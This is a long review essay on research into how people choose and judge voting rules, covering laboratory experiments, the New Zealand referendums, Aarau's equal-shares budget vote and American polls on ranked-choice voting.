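Only François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy had a serious chance of winning under the official two-round system. Their supporters were about 20 percentage points more likely than other participants to prefer that system, after allowing for education, age, sex and right-wing views. Right-wing voters were about 10 points more likely than others to prefer a rule that gives each person a single vote. The researchers suggest that people on the right are less open to new rules and may see an election more as a way to choose a leader than to express opinions. People who had voted for someone other than their favourite under the official system were 6 points less likely to prefer it, but this effect disappeared when the researchers measured self-interest by the favourite's share of the vote.

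Self-interest therefore had the largest measured effect, but it may not account for all 20 points, because supporters of the main parties may generally be more content with existing institutions. Self-interest also doesn't explain why ranked-choice voting was so popular. On the website it gave much the same result as plurality and the two-round system. Only approval voting greatly helped an outsider, the centrist François Bayrou, who won 9 per cent of the official vote but had 41 per cent approval. The researchers published these results only after the election, so anyone who chose ranked-choice voting to help an outsider had to guess its effect and was probably wrong. The participants were also unusually educated and left-wing, and the weights could correct only for how they voted.

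### Choosing without knowing one's position

A survey can't assign people to parties, but in a laboratory researchers can decide at random how much each participant earns from each result. They then ask some participants to choose a voting rule after learning these amounts and others to choose before. Those who choose before are said to be behind a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea that principles of justice are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. If the two groups choose differently, self-interest is the likely reason.

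However, choices made behind the veil of ignorance don't show that people care about fairness, even though the veil removes bias. A selfish person who might end up in any position will choose the rule that pays most on average, and a generous person may choose the same rule for everyone's benefit. To distinguish these motives, researchers need to compare rules that pay about the same on average, so that people have no financial reason to prefer one.

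*Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Weber, 2014) used both kinds of comparison. In its experiment, 223 people in Amsterdam, mostly students, chose voting rules for an assembly where each group has one representative, as each country does in the Council of the European Union. Theorists disagree about how much power larger groups should have in such an assembly. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed making a group's power proportional to the square root of its size, so that a group four times as large has twice the power. A rival rule makes power proportional to size itself.

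One of Weber's examples had four groups of 19, 15, 3 and 3 members. Under the square-root rule, a proposal passed if the largest group and any two others supported it. Under the proportional rule, it passed if the two largest groups supported it, so the small groups had no influence. The table shows each member's chance of getting the result they want, assuming everyone in a group agrees and each group is equally likely to be for or against.

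| Group | Square-root rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 members | 75% | 75% |
| 15 members | 62.5% | 75% |
| Each group of 3 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Average of all 40 people | 68.4% | 71.3% |

Participants earned €12.50 if the vote went their way. Those who knew which group they were in mostly chose the rule that favoured it, whichever theory the rule followed. Those who did not know preferred the proportional rule, which also paid slightly more on average. But they still preferred it when Weber drew each person's opinion separately, which made expected earnings almost equal across the rules, so something other than money must have influenced them, perhaps the idea that larger groups should count for more. They saw only diagrams of which combinations of groups could pass a proposal, so they may just have checked whether the big groups were included.

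### Egalitarian values and approval voting

Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, tried to identify the principle behind people's choice of voting rule. Their 252 participants, mostly students in Britain and France, voted in groups of 21. Each group member had a different position on a scale from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. After each election, participants earned nine points minus their distance from the winner, with a minimum of zero.

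Each group held four elections under plurality and four under approval voting, and members kept the same position throughout each series. Suppose the centrist at 10 wins all four plurality elections, but under approval voting the centrist wins twice and the candidates at 5 and 15 win once each.

| | Points under plurality | Points under approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Person at 3 | 8 | 11 |
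| Person at 10 | 36 | 26 |
| Average of all 21 people | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Number of people who earn nothing | 4 | 0 |

A selfish person would want plurality if they were at 10 and approval voting if they were at 3. Someone who didn't know their position would have little financial reason to prefer either, but an egalitarian could prefer approval voting because it gives everyone something. The real results were similar but less clear-cut. Both rules paid an average of 15.0 points over four elections, and on average 19.0 of the 21 people earned something under approval voting, compared with 17.6 under plurality.

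Participants then received new positions and chose a rule for one more election, once before learning their position and once after. The researchers applied the choice of one randomly drawn participant. Approval voting got 62 per cent of the choices before participants learned their position and 60 per cent after. These totals could be similar even if people were selfish, because each rule benefits some positions. Between the two choices, 30 per cent of participants switched rules.

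Self-interest had a weaker effect than the researchers expected. When participants knew their position, they were about 2 percentage points more likely to choose approval voting for each extra point it had earned for that position and its mirror image, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). At the end, participants answered two questions about equality in society, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 to 8. Behind the veil, when participants did not know their position, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose approval voting for each step towards equality on this scale (p = 0.04). The gap between the least and most egalitarian participants was about 30 percentage points. When participants knew their position, the gap was about 15 points and again could be chance.

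Egalitarian values made a difference mainly in sessions where approval voting had spread the points more widely than the other rule, and they made no difference where the two rules had spread the points equally widely. So egalitarians probably did not favor approval voting just because it let them mark several names. Bol and colleagues call the evidence for the role of values strong, but the main estimates are only just statistically significant, and some lose significance when the researchers add control variables.

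It is also unclear why egalitarians chose approval voting. Approval voting spread the points more widely over four elections, because people kept their positions while the winners varied, but each choice in the second stage applied to only one election. In a single election, a win for the centrist gives points to 17 people, while a win for the candidate at 5 or 15 gives points to 14. Plurality elected the centrist slightly more often, so an egalitarian thinking only about the next election should have preferred plurality. The egalitarian participants may have been thinking about how the rule works over time, which is a sensible way to choose a lasting rule, or they may have stuck with whichever rule had seemed fairer before.

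### Protecting a minority one might belong to

Even a selfish person has a reason to protect minorities if they don't yet know whether they will be in one. Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, asked 130 people in Nuremberg how many votes a project should need in a group of five whose members would learn only later whether they would gain or lose from it. Suppose each member has a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. If three members gain and two lose, the group loses €4, so three votes should not be enough. If everyone votes in their own interest, the group can expect to earn €2.30 with a four-vote rule, €1.32 if the project needs all five votes and €0.99 with a simple majority. Each member can expect a fifth of these amounts, so the four-vote rule, which protects the minority, is also best for a selfish member.

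Across 21 such situations, participants generally required more votes when the losses were larger than the gains, but they didn't adjust enough. When the project should have needed all five votes, 48 per cent of participants required all five, and nearly a fifth chose a rule that let one or two supporters decide. If everyone had voted selfishly under the rules participants proposed, groups would have lost about 38 per cent of the money they could have earned. Only 4 per cent of participants proposed simple majority rule more than half the time, so it had no special appeal.

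Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people are drawn towards balanced rules. Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because someone who should choose the highest threshold can only err by choosing a lower one. The paper also reports that 73 per cent of participants never proposed a rule that let a single voter decide, but this can't be right if 48 per cent of the choices in some situations were for unanimity, which gives every voter a veto.

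Participants made some systematic mistakes. When possible gains and losses were both €2.50, a simple majority was the best rule however likely a loss was, because the vote would reveal how many people stood to lose. Yet participants asked for 3.7 votes on average when a loss was twice as likely as a gain, and only 2.4 when a gain was twice as likely as a loss. They seem to have judged whether they wanted the project instead of how the group should decide. Supermajority rules can therefore fail to protect minorities even when people choose them impartially.

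*Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, a 2020 version of the study, reports that groups still did better under the rules participants proposed than under a simple majority rule imposed by the researchers. In a later version, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues find that a small number of participants caused a large share of the losses. Impartiality may not be necessary for an improvement. In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) let people choose a rule after learning what they would gain or lose, and these groups also did better than groups with an imposed majority rule. This can happen if some members are willing to choose a rule against their own interest.

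### When the ballot lets selfish options win

A fair result doesn't necessarily require unselfish voters. *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) reports three experiments in which a total of 5,820 people used plurality, approval voting and the Borda count to vote on how to divide money. In the laboratory, each electorate had six people, two from each of three groups. One set of options paid each member as follows.

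| Winning option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours group 1 | €19 | €11 | €9 |
| Favours group 2 | €9 | €19 | €11 |
| Favours group 3 | €11 | €9 | €19 |
| Equal payments | €13 | €13 | €13 |
| Largest total | €18 | €16 | €8 |

The researchers also held elections with only one of the two compromises on the ballot. The next table shows how often one of the three selfish options won, with ties broken at random.

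| Compromises available | Plurality | Approval voting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments only | 61% | 26% | 3% |
| Largest total only | 67% | 45% | 62% |
| Both | 54% | 19% | 9% |

When equal payments are the only compromise available, everyone earns most from their own group's option and second most from equal payments. If everyone votes selfishly, plurality produces a three-way tie between the groups' own options. With equally selfish voters, the Borda count elects equal payments by 12 points to 8 for each of the others.

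Equal payments still received 28 per cent of the votes under plurality, but these votes aren't clear evidence of fairness either. The equal option pays €13 for certain, and a random choice among the three selfish options pays the same on average, so a cautious selfish person might also vote for equal payments. Participants were much less willing to vote for a compromise that would cost them money. When the only compromise was the option with the largest total payment, the group that would lose from it gave it 2 per cent of their plurality votes. That option was also unequal, so they may also have rejected it on principle.

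Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier found many tactical votes, which could have been a serious problem for the Borda count, but the compromises won more often than they would have if everyone had voted selfishly and honestly. Participants saw no results between elections, so they had little chance to learn which tactics worked. The researchers estimate that methods based on successive elimination, such as ranked-choice voting, would have elected selfish options even more often than plurality did. Nobody cast a ranked-choice ballot, so the estimate relies on preferences that participants revealed in a separate task. If the estimate is right, the rule that visitors to the French website liked best would have been one of the worst at finding a compromise.

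### Stakes, group size and knowing who will gain

None of these experiments shows what share of people would be fair-minded in other settings. In the study of plurality and approval voting, participants gave up almost no money by following their principles. In the example above, the person at 10 earned 2.5 points more per election under plurality. But their choice of rule had a one in 21 chance of being applied, and the election had a one in two chance of counting for a third of their variable pay. For a participant in France, where a point was worth €1, choosing selfishly was therefore worth about two cents.

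Weber's participants had even less to gain, since each choice had only about one chance in a thousand of being applied, yet most of those who knew their group chose in its favour. An arrow pointed to their group in a diagram of the winning combinations, which made their interest easy to see. Bol and colleagues' participants saw only how often each candidate had won under each rule and had to work out their own interest from that. The difference suggests that whether people choose in their own interest depends on how clearly they can see what they stand to gain, as well as on how much it is. Hoffmann and Renes similarly found that their participants' preferences followed what each method had actually paid, not what it should have paid in theory, and that they often refused to give up a method that suited them for a more efficient one.

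In a referendum campaign, parties can tell their supporters which rule would help the party, and the result affects who governs. Blais and colleagues cite a study of a 2004 proposal in Colorado to divide the state's electoral votes proportionally instead of giving them all to the winner. Citizens whose party was likely to lose in their state were much more likely to support such a reform. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how many people would choose a rule on principle in a real campaign.

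A large electorate may have the opposite effect. According to Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, people in earlier experiments were more willing to support an ethical option in a large election, where one vote is unlikely to decide the result. Their own findings about the three ballots held up in electorates of both 30 and 1,200, although the online stakes were only a few pounds. But those voters were dividing money. In the experiments where participants chose voting rules, each rule governed fewer than 50 people, so those experiments can't show whether principles have more influence when millions vote.

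People are also more likely to choose on principle when they don't know who will gain, and real reforms involve some of this uncertainty because a voting rule may last for decades. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, citizens' assemblies spent almost a year on electoral systems before recommending one. A later study, described by Blais and colleagues, found that the members chose according to the democratic values they considered most important, and that party loyalty seemed to have no effect. The members also had far more time to learn than an ordinary voter. The proposals in the two Canadian provinces then failed in referendums, but party interest doesn't seem to have decided those votes either.

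## How familiarity shapes opinions of voting rules

Voters in British Columbia and Ontario may also have turned down their assemblies' proposals because they knew the existing rule better. Familiarity can influence opinion through status quo bias, the exposure effect or learning from use, and each should produce a different pattern of opinion.

Status quo bias is a preference for the existing arrangement because it exists. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988. In one of their experiments, people deciding how to invest an inheritance were more likely to choose an investment when they read that the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pointed out that staying put can be sensible, because change takes effort and the alternative may turn out worse. In 2009 the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall suggested that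 people also favor the status quo for a less sensible reason, because they take the mere existence of something as a sign that it is good. They found, for example, that people thought a shape more attractive when they read that it was more common. In the same way, a person might think plurality fair because their country uses it.

The exposure effect depends on repetition. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that the more often people had seen nonsense words and unfamiliar written characters, the more they liked them, although they had learned nothing about them. With learning from use, people change their opinion because they find out how a rule works or which options win under it, and this may make them like the rule less.

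Suppose a town replaces plurality with the Borda count.

| | When opinion of the Borda count changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | As soon as it becomes the official rule, even among people who have never used it | Up |
| Exposure effect | Gradually, as people keep meeting it, even if they don't understand it | Up |
| Learning from use | When people discover something about it, such as that compromises often win or that tactical voting works | Up or down |

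Only learning gives people a reason that bears on the merits of the rule.

### Do people favour their own country's rule?

Plescia and colleagues found little variation between countries and little sign of status quo bias. If people simply liked what their own country does, the British would mind disproportional results less than Austrians or Swedes do. Respondents had an opportunity to show national loyalty, because they rated their satisfaction with the rules they had just used "for elections in" their own country.

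*Electoral System Preferences of Citizens Compared* reports a similar result from a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random. The researchers chose three countries with different systems, partly to check for status quo bias. The Netherlands is almost purely proportional, Germany is mostly proportional but excludes parties below 5 per cent, and the United Kingdom uses plurality. The preference for proportional systems was much the same in all three. Blais and colleagues also found only small differences between countries when they asked people in 15 countries to rate election results.

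However, these respondents judged features and results, and may not have recognised their own system among them. The studies therefore show that decades of plurality voting have not led the British to like lopsided parliaments, but they don't show how people react to a proposal to abolish a system they know by name. In referendums, the existing system has often won, though some voters may have kept it to avoid the risks of change and not because they were biased towards it.

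Evidence from the United States looks more like a preference for the familiar. In two surveys reported in *Choosing to Vote As Usual*, by the think tank New America, Americans voted with single-choice, approval, ranked and scored ballots and rated their satisfaction with each. Respondents were most satisfied with the single vote, especially the oldest, while education made no difference. People who had already used ranked ballots were more positive about ranked-choice voting, which New America interprets as status quo bias. But exposure and learning would have the same effect, and places that adopt ranked ballots may have had more residents who liked them to begin with. The age pattern fits the exposure effect, since older people have cast the most single votes, but they may also find new ballots more tiresome.

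### New Zealand's change of mind

New Zealand's voters judged the same proportional system before they had used it and again after 15 years of use. In a 1992 referendum, about 85 per cent of those voting chose to replace first past the post. In 1993, 54 per cent chose the mixed-member proportional system, in which people vote for a local candidate and for a party, and the party votes determine how many seats each party gets. Status quo bias evidently did not decide that vote. Many New Zealanders were angry with both main parties, which had pushed through unpopular economic reforms.

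Opinion turned against the new system soon after its first election in 1996. The parties took about two months to form a government, and the coalition broke up in 1998. If people liked a system simply because it was in force, support should have risen. Voters seem instead to have judged the system by their experience of it.

By 2011, 58 per cent of New Zealand voters chose to keep the mixed-member proportional system. They may have been responding to later coalitions, which had worked better, but repeated exposure to the system would also produce a slow recovery in support. Nobody under 36 had ever voted in a general election under first past the post, so part of the change may have come from new voters rather than from people changing their minds. Support was also only about four percentage points higher than in 1993, and the two referendums asked different questions. In 1993 voters chose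 between two named systems. In 2011 they first decided whether to keep the current system, then said which of four alternatives they would prefer if the country changed. First past the post was the most popular alternative, with about 47 per cent of the valid votes.

### The vote in Aarau

The Swiss town of Aarau offers a closer look at opinion before and after a first use of equal shares. In 2023 the town, which has about 22,000 people, used the method to divide 50,000 francs among projects proposed by residents. According to Yang and colleagues, the town based its choice of ballot and counting method on preliminary results from their experiment with Zurich students. It explained equal shares on its website before the vote and published a comparison with the greedy count afterwards.

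Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* that residents proposed 161 ideas, 33 of which reached the ballot. From 12 to 25 June, 1,703 people divided ten points each among at least three projects. Teenagers and foreigners could take part, and 9 per cent of the voters were not Swiss. Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy count would have funded seven. The main loser was a "wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, to which a third of the voters had given points. It would have cost 20,000 francs, two fifths of the budget.

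About 3,600 people answered a survey between January and March, and 808 answered another between July and September, including 252 who had voted. The table shows what Pournaras and colleagues asked and how opinion changed among voters whose answers they could match.

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Three ways to choose among five imaginary projects with five voters | Results chosen by three counting methods, first without and then with explanations |
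| Methods offered | "Most votes", "most of the budget", "satisfy most voters" | The greedy count and two versions of equal shares |
| Preferred equal shares | 54% | 80% |
| Found equal shares fairer | 45% | 89% |

Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, summarises these results by writing that "26% and 44% more citizens" preferred the new methods and found them fairer, respectively, after voting. These are differences in percentage points (80 minus 54 and 89 minus 45). The number of people holding each view rose by about 48 and 98 per cent. Although the quotation refers to citizens, the figures cover only the 252 voters who answered both surveys, about 15 per cent of those who voted. In that group, 26 points is a net change of about 65 people and 44 points about 110.

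The change in the options makes the comparison less reliable. In the first survey, one of the three methods was equal shares ("satisfy most voters"), while in the second two were. If the researchers counted both versions as support for equal shares, a person picking at random would have supported it one time in three before the vote and two times in three afterwards. If they compared only two methods in the first survey, a person picking at random would have chosen equal shares half the time. Either way, the change could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because 80 and 89 per cent are well above two thirds.

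After the vote, at least 9 per cent of these voters found equal shares fairer but did not prefer it. Voters can also find a method fairer than the greedy count without being very enthusiastic about it. On a scale from 0 to 10, Aarau respondents' agreement averaged 8.4 that they accepted the outcome, but only 5.8 that it accurately represented the will of the citizens.

### Altruism and compromise

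Pournaras and colleagues attribute the shift to democratic values. They trained a neural network to predict from voters' traits who would move to equal shares, move away from it or stay put. It correctly predicted the method voters preferred after reading the explanations 86 per cent of the time. They then estimated how much each trait contributed. Voters who moved to equal shares tended to be altruistic, willing to compromise and in favour of more expressive ballots, while those who moved to the greedy count tended to be mistrustful, dissatisfied and self-interested. The researchers say these traits "causally explain" the shift.

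A model can predict a change of opinion accurately without showing what caused it. The measures are also narrower than their names suggest. The researchers measured altruism by how little weight people gave to "benefit for myself" when choosing projects. They measured willingness to compromise by asking which method would do most to make people accept a result in which neither of their two projects had won. The answer to that question is already an opinion about voting methods, so it isn't surprising that it helps to predict another one.

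Self-interest predicted changes in preference at least as well as willingness to compromise did. When the network predicted these changes after voters had seen only the results, the most useful trait was whether someone had supported the bees' paradise. Removing that trait lowered the network's score by 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 for willingness to compromise. People who wanted the project had an ordinary reason to prefer the counting method that would have funded it, and it seems unfair to associate them, as the researchers do, with "democratic backsliding". The survey also can't confirm Pournaras's suggestion that adopting such methods helps to build democratic values in society. The researchers measured altruism and compromise before the vote, so the survey can show only that people who already had these attitudes responded differently to the method.

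### Other explanations for the shift in Aarau

Everyone in the comparison chose to vote and then to answer a second survey, which only about a quarter of those invited did. Residents who found the project pointless or the count annoying probably either did not vote or did not answer the survey.

The researchers also had no comparison group, because the whole town used equal shares. If Aarau had used the greedy count, residents might have become fonder of that method instead. The second survey included more than 500 people who had not voted, whose answers could serve as a rough check. If their opinions changed as much as the voters' did, using the method did not cause the change.

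Enthusiasm for the project may also have shaped opinions. The researchers designed the process with the city, held meetings to explain it, and called its methods fair. After the vote, the city's website emphasised that equal shares had funded 17 projects instead of seven and that every district had received some money. Some people who then said equal shares was fairer may have been repeating what they had read. The researchers conclude that results were enough to change people's minds, since explanations added only about 5 per cent to the shift. But respondents had been able to read explanations for months, so those in the survey may have contained little that was new to them.

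Finally, a count that funds more than half the projects on the ballot will leave most voters with something they wanted, which might explain the shift. Pournaras and colleagues tested this by comparing winners and losers, defined in several ways, and found that even supporters of the bees' paradise had come to prefer equal shares. This is the study's best evidence that satisfaction with the winning projects was not the only cause. However, the researchers divided voters into 24 overlapping groups by combining winners, losers, satisfied and dissatisfied people, and in some groups opinion moved towards the greedy count. With 252 voters, many of these groups must have been small.

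The second survey also began only weeks after the vote, before any winning project had been carried out. By the end of 2024 residents had completed nine of the 17, five had been given more time, and three had proved impossible. The survey therefore didn't measure what residents thought of the method once some of the winning projects had failed.

### Routine votes and new ones

If people stop thinking about a procedure once they are used to it, their opinions of it should be less detailed. To look for this, Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024) compared four Swiss studies in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*. Two were about familiar majority decisions. In one, Weil and Hänggli Fricker described imaginary municipal decisions to 90 respondents, and the other covered the real annual budget vote in the municipality of Ehrendingen. The remaining two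 were about participatory budgeting with equal shares, one among the 180 Zurich students and one in Aarau.

As with the imaginary decisions, a single factor accounted for most of the variation (about 65 per cent) in the Ehrendingen answers about influence, fairness and acceptance. In Aarau the answers formed two separate groups. The researchers conclude that people judge a routine procedure as a whole, without much thought, but weigh the aspects of a new one separately.

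The difference may come from the questions asked. Ehrendingen's residents rated how fair the vote was and how fairly they felt treated. In Aarau, the two questions meant to measure fairness were whether the money should have gone to fewer, more expensive projects and whether the winners were too similar. Both concern the choice of projects, and someone who accepts the result and feels influential could agree or disagree with either. The difference is therefore weak evidence that novelty made people think harder.

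Familiarity also didn't make opponents of Ehrendingen's budget think the vote was fair. In 2020, when the pandemic had turned the usual assembly into a postal vote, 245 residents rated its fairness 8.7 out of 10 on average. But the median rating was 9 among the 192 who had voted with the winning side and only 3 among the 23 who had not. A year later the medians were 9 and 7, although only 16 opponents answered. The 2020 opponents who thought the process was fair were not significantly more accepting of the budget than those who thought the process was unfair, but the groups had only eight and 16 people.

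Few of the Zurich students had heard of participatory budgeting, so they had no habit to rely on. When they chose which count should decide their own payment, the best predictor was the difference in their satisfaction with the two results, followed by the difference in perceived fairness. Differences in how much they trusted or understood the two counts had no clear effect. Their trust in the greedy count rose from 3.07 to 3.31 out of 5 after they read an explanation of it, but their rating of its fairness did not change. The explanation may have made them more comfortable with the method without improving their opinion of it, which would be consistent with the exposure effect.

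### Separating habit from learning

To tell habit from learning, researchers would have to vary which voting rule people use independently of what they know about voting rules. Suppose 160 housing cooperatives vote every year on a small repair budget, and researchers randomly assign them to four groups of 40.

| | No explanation of equal shares | Explanation with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the greedy count | Comparison group | Knowledge without use |
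| Switches to equal shares | Use without explanation | Use and knowledge |

Before the experiment and after each of several annual votes, all members would answer the same questions, with the same options, and take a short test of how well they understand the count. Researchers would also survey them once after the switch becomes official but before anyone votes. A jump in support at that point would suggest status quo bias. If support then rises each year among people who use equal shares but whose test scores don't improve, exposure is the likelier cause. If opinion changes among people who have only read about the method, or changes most among those whose scores improve, they are learning, which could raise or lower support.

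The researchers could remove most of the effect of winning by comparing cooperatives in years when both counts would have funded the same repairs. They would need roughly 390 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50 and 60 per cent support, and more in practice because members of the same cooperative influence each other.

Cities could run a simpler version. Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland both used equal shares after Aarau did. A city that plans to introduce it district by district could choose the order by lot and use the districts still waiting as the comparison group that Aarau lacked.

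## What American voters say about ranked-choice voting

Some Americans have voted with ranked ballots for years, while most never have, so researchers can compare people who know ranked-choice voting with people who have only read about it. FairVote, which campaigns for the rule, reports in *Exit poll* (2025) that more than 50 American cities, counties and states, home to 17 million people, now use it.

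Polls and news reports often fail to separate whether voters understand the ballot, like the rule, think it is fair, and trust the result. An Alaskan might rank four candidates easily, dislike having to study them all, think it fair that a minor candidate can't split the vote, and still doubt that officials counted the transfers correctly. *NYC Exit Survey* (Griffiths 2025) reports that New Yorkers find the rule "simple, fair, and easy to use", but FairVote's announcement of the same poll includes no question about fairness.

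### Understanding the ballot

Voters who have just filled in a ranked ballot nearly always report that it was easy. Edison Research polled New Yorkers in June 2021, when the city first used the rule in its party primaries, and 95 per cent found the ballot simple (Huang, *Exit poll*). Common Cause New York and Rank the Vote NYC, which support the rule, commissioned the poll. In June 2025 SurveyUSA interviewed 991 Democratic primary voters for FairVote, by phone and online. Of these, 96 per cent found the ballot simple, and 81 per cent said they understood the rule extremely or very well.

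Alaska's figures are slightly lower. Alaskans for Better Elections, which had campaigned for the state's new system, published exit polls after each of the early elections. In August 2022, 85 per cent of respondents found the process simple (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Ranked Choice Voting Lifts Unexpected Hopeful in Alaska Election*, 2022). The figure was 79 per cent that November (Moser, *Polling Shows Alaskan Voters Received Clear Instructions on the System*, written for the group, 2022) and 84 per cent in November 2024 (Patinkin, *Alaska Exit Poll Results*, 2024).

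Portland, Oregon, first used ranked ballots in November 2024. Its elections office hired the research firm FM3 to poll 1,658 voters, and City of Portland's *Exit Poll* (2024) reports that 91 per cent said they understood how to fill in the ballot. This official result is close to what the campaigners found, but it includes people who understood the ballot only "somewhat well". Among voters of colour, 86 per cent said they understood it, but only 48 per cent very well. In District 1, in the east of the city, 89 per cent said they understood it, and 55 per cent very well.

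High percentages mean little unless we know how voters elsewhere would answer. *Self-Reported Understanding of Ranked-Choice Voting* (Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey, 2019) reports a November 2014 survey of 1,220 voters in four California cities that used the rule and 969 in similar cities that used plurality. The interviewers asked how easy people had found the voting instructions.

| Found the instructions | Plurality cities | Ranked-choice cities |
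|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 73% | 61% |
| Somewhat easy | 20% | 27% |
| Very easy, white voters only | 80% | 62% |
| Very easy, other voters only | 65% | 60% |

Plurality ballots had the instruction "Vote for One". Ranked ballots listed every candidate in three columns, and voters had to mark a different name in each. The difference in the table remained when the researchers controlled for race, age, sex, education and interest in the election. It probably didn't arise because voters in the ranked-choice cities were less confident in general, since both groups reported understanding California's primary system equally well.

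The racial gap in how easy voters found the ballot instructions was smaller in the ranked-choice cities, although critics had feared that ranked ballots would confuse minority voters most. The gap was smaller mainly because white voters there found the instructions harder than white voters elsewhere did. Older people had more trouble. The researchers estimate that a typical 75-year-old had an 81 per cent chance of finding the instructions very easy in a plurality city and a 57 per cent chance in a ranked-choice city.

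Respondents also rated how well they understood their city's voting rule, which was identified by name. In the plurality cities, 14 per cent chose "not at all well", slightly more than the 13 per cent who said so of ranked-choice voting. Many of them probably didn't recognise the word "plurality", since they had just voted under that rule.

None of these surveys could check a respondent's answers against their ballot, so someone whose ballot was invalid might still have called it simple. In New York's 2021 primaries, officials voided more ballots for overvotes (usually two candidates marked at the same rank) in districts with lower incomes and less education, according to *More Chances, Fewer Problems*. New Yorkers surveyed during those elections reported better understanding of ranked-choice voting than voters in other cities, but people of colour in New York were less likely to report ranking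 several candidates for mayor (Donovan, Tolbert and Harper, 2022, *Demographic differences in understanding and utilization of ranked choice voting*). In a 2018 exit poll in Santa Fe that asked about confusion directly, 16 per cent of respondents said they had felt very or somewhat confused, according to Atkeson, McKown-Dawson and Santucci in *The impact of voter confusion in ranked choice voting*.

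### Liking the rule after using it

Most people who have used the rule also want to keep it, though by smaller majorities. In the 2021 New York poll, 77 per cent wanted it in future local elections. In 2025, 42 per cent wanted to extend it to the city's general elections, 34 per cent wanted to keep it for primaries only, and 17 per cent wanted to stop using it. An earlier poll, of 635 voters in two Queens special elections in February 2021, was less favourable. *Exit Polls*, from the news site IVN, reports that 77 per cent of Asian voters and two thirds of Black voters supported continued use, but 51 per cent of white voters opposed it.

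In Portland, FM3 ran a second poll for the Coalition of Communities of Color, interviewing 620 voters from 6 to 10 November 2024, as Axios' *New polling shows most Portlanders prefer ranked choice* (2025) reports. FairVote's *Poll* reports that 63 per cent thought ranked-choice voting in the mayor's race was better than the previous system, "in which voters only chose one candidate", and 28 per cent thought it worse. The word "only" may have raised support by making the old ballot sound restrictive.

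For Portland's council, 59 per cent preferred the new system and 31 per cent the old one. The new system also replaced citywide contests with districts that each elect several members by a proportional form of ranked voting. Since 84 per cent thought electing members by district would represent their area better, some of the support may have had little to do with ranking. About seven in ten voters also wished they had known more about the candidates, who numbered over a hundred.

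Voters' support for ranked-choice voting also depends on the rule it replaces. After San Francisco's first ranked election in 2004, about three fifths of those who voted in person and over three quarters of those who voted by post preferred the new rule to the old one. But the old rule was a runoff, which could require voters to return for a second election. In most other American cities the alternative is plurality, which requires much less effort from voters.

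### People who have never used it

Researchers have also asked Americans to vote with ranked ballots in surveys. The earliest of these experiments, Nielson's *Ranked Choice Voting and Attitudes toward Democracy in the United States* (2017), used fictional candidates. Ranking them did not make participants more favourable to ranked-choice voting, and participants did not think it produced fairer outcomes than plurality. Joseph Cerrone and Cynthia McClintock (2021) ran simulated elections with just under 3,500 people, who were less satisfied with ranked-choice voting than with plurality or a runoff.

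Electoral Reform Research Group's *Ranked Choice Voting is an Acquired Taste* describes an experiment in autumn 2020 in which 1,000 American adults voted for president with both a single-choice ballot and a ranked one, in random order. The candidates were Donald Trump, Joe Biden and three from outside the main parties. Participants preferred the single-choice ballot by 78 per cent to 22. Large majorities found both ballots easy, so understanding was not the main obstacle to support for ranked voting. On a scale from 1 to 4, the single-choice ballot averaged 3.54 for ease and the ranked ballot 3.37.

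A larger experiment produced a similar result. In *Support for Ranked Choice Voting and Partisanship of Voters*, Anthony, Kimball and colleagues (2021) had nearly 15,000 people vote with both ballots between April and August 2021, first among four potential 2024 presidential candidates and then among ten. Participants rated their satisfaction with each ballot from 0 to 10, then said which they preferred.

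| Respondents | Ranked ballot | Single vote | Preferred the ranked ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.3 | 6.6 | 19% |
| Latino | 6.0 | 6.9 | 26% |
| Black | 6.3 | 7.1 | 23% |
| Asian American | 6.0 | 6.8 | 31% |

Some participants read only that they would rank the candidates. Others also read how ballots transfer to voters' next choices until a candidate has a majority. The longer description lowered satisfaction with the ranked ballot by 0.15 to 0.37 points, although the researchers had expected it to increase support. A longer description of plurality, which mentioned that a candidate can win without a majority, lowered satisfaction with plurality by about as much. Neither longer description changed which ballot people preferred.

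In Zurich, by contrast, an explanation made students think equal shares was fairer. They compared two actual results, while the Americans read about a procedure without seeing an election in which it changed the winner. That may be why the transfers, which campaigners consider the main attraction, made so little impression on the Americans.

### Why exit polls and experiments disagree

The most obvious difference between the two kinds of study is whether people have used the rule. Anthony and colleagues cite several studies in which people who knew ranked-choice voting better were more favourable to it, though cities that adopt the rule tend to be liberal, and their voters may have favoured it from the start. Status quo bias would also raise support for the ranked ballot in New York, where primaries already use it, and lower support in a national survey, where it is a novelty.

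The wording of the question probably matters at least as much. On 7 June 2021, shortly before the city's first ranked primaries, John Zogby Strategies' *Poll of Likely Voters in New York City* (2021) found that 75 per cent of 1,003 likely voters agreed with letting people rank up to five candidates. Few of them could have used such a ballot in the city. People can easily agree to more choice when the question mentions no drawback. Respondents in the national experiments had to give up the single vote to get the ranked ballot, and most refused.

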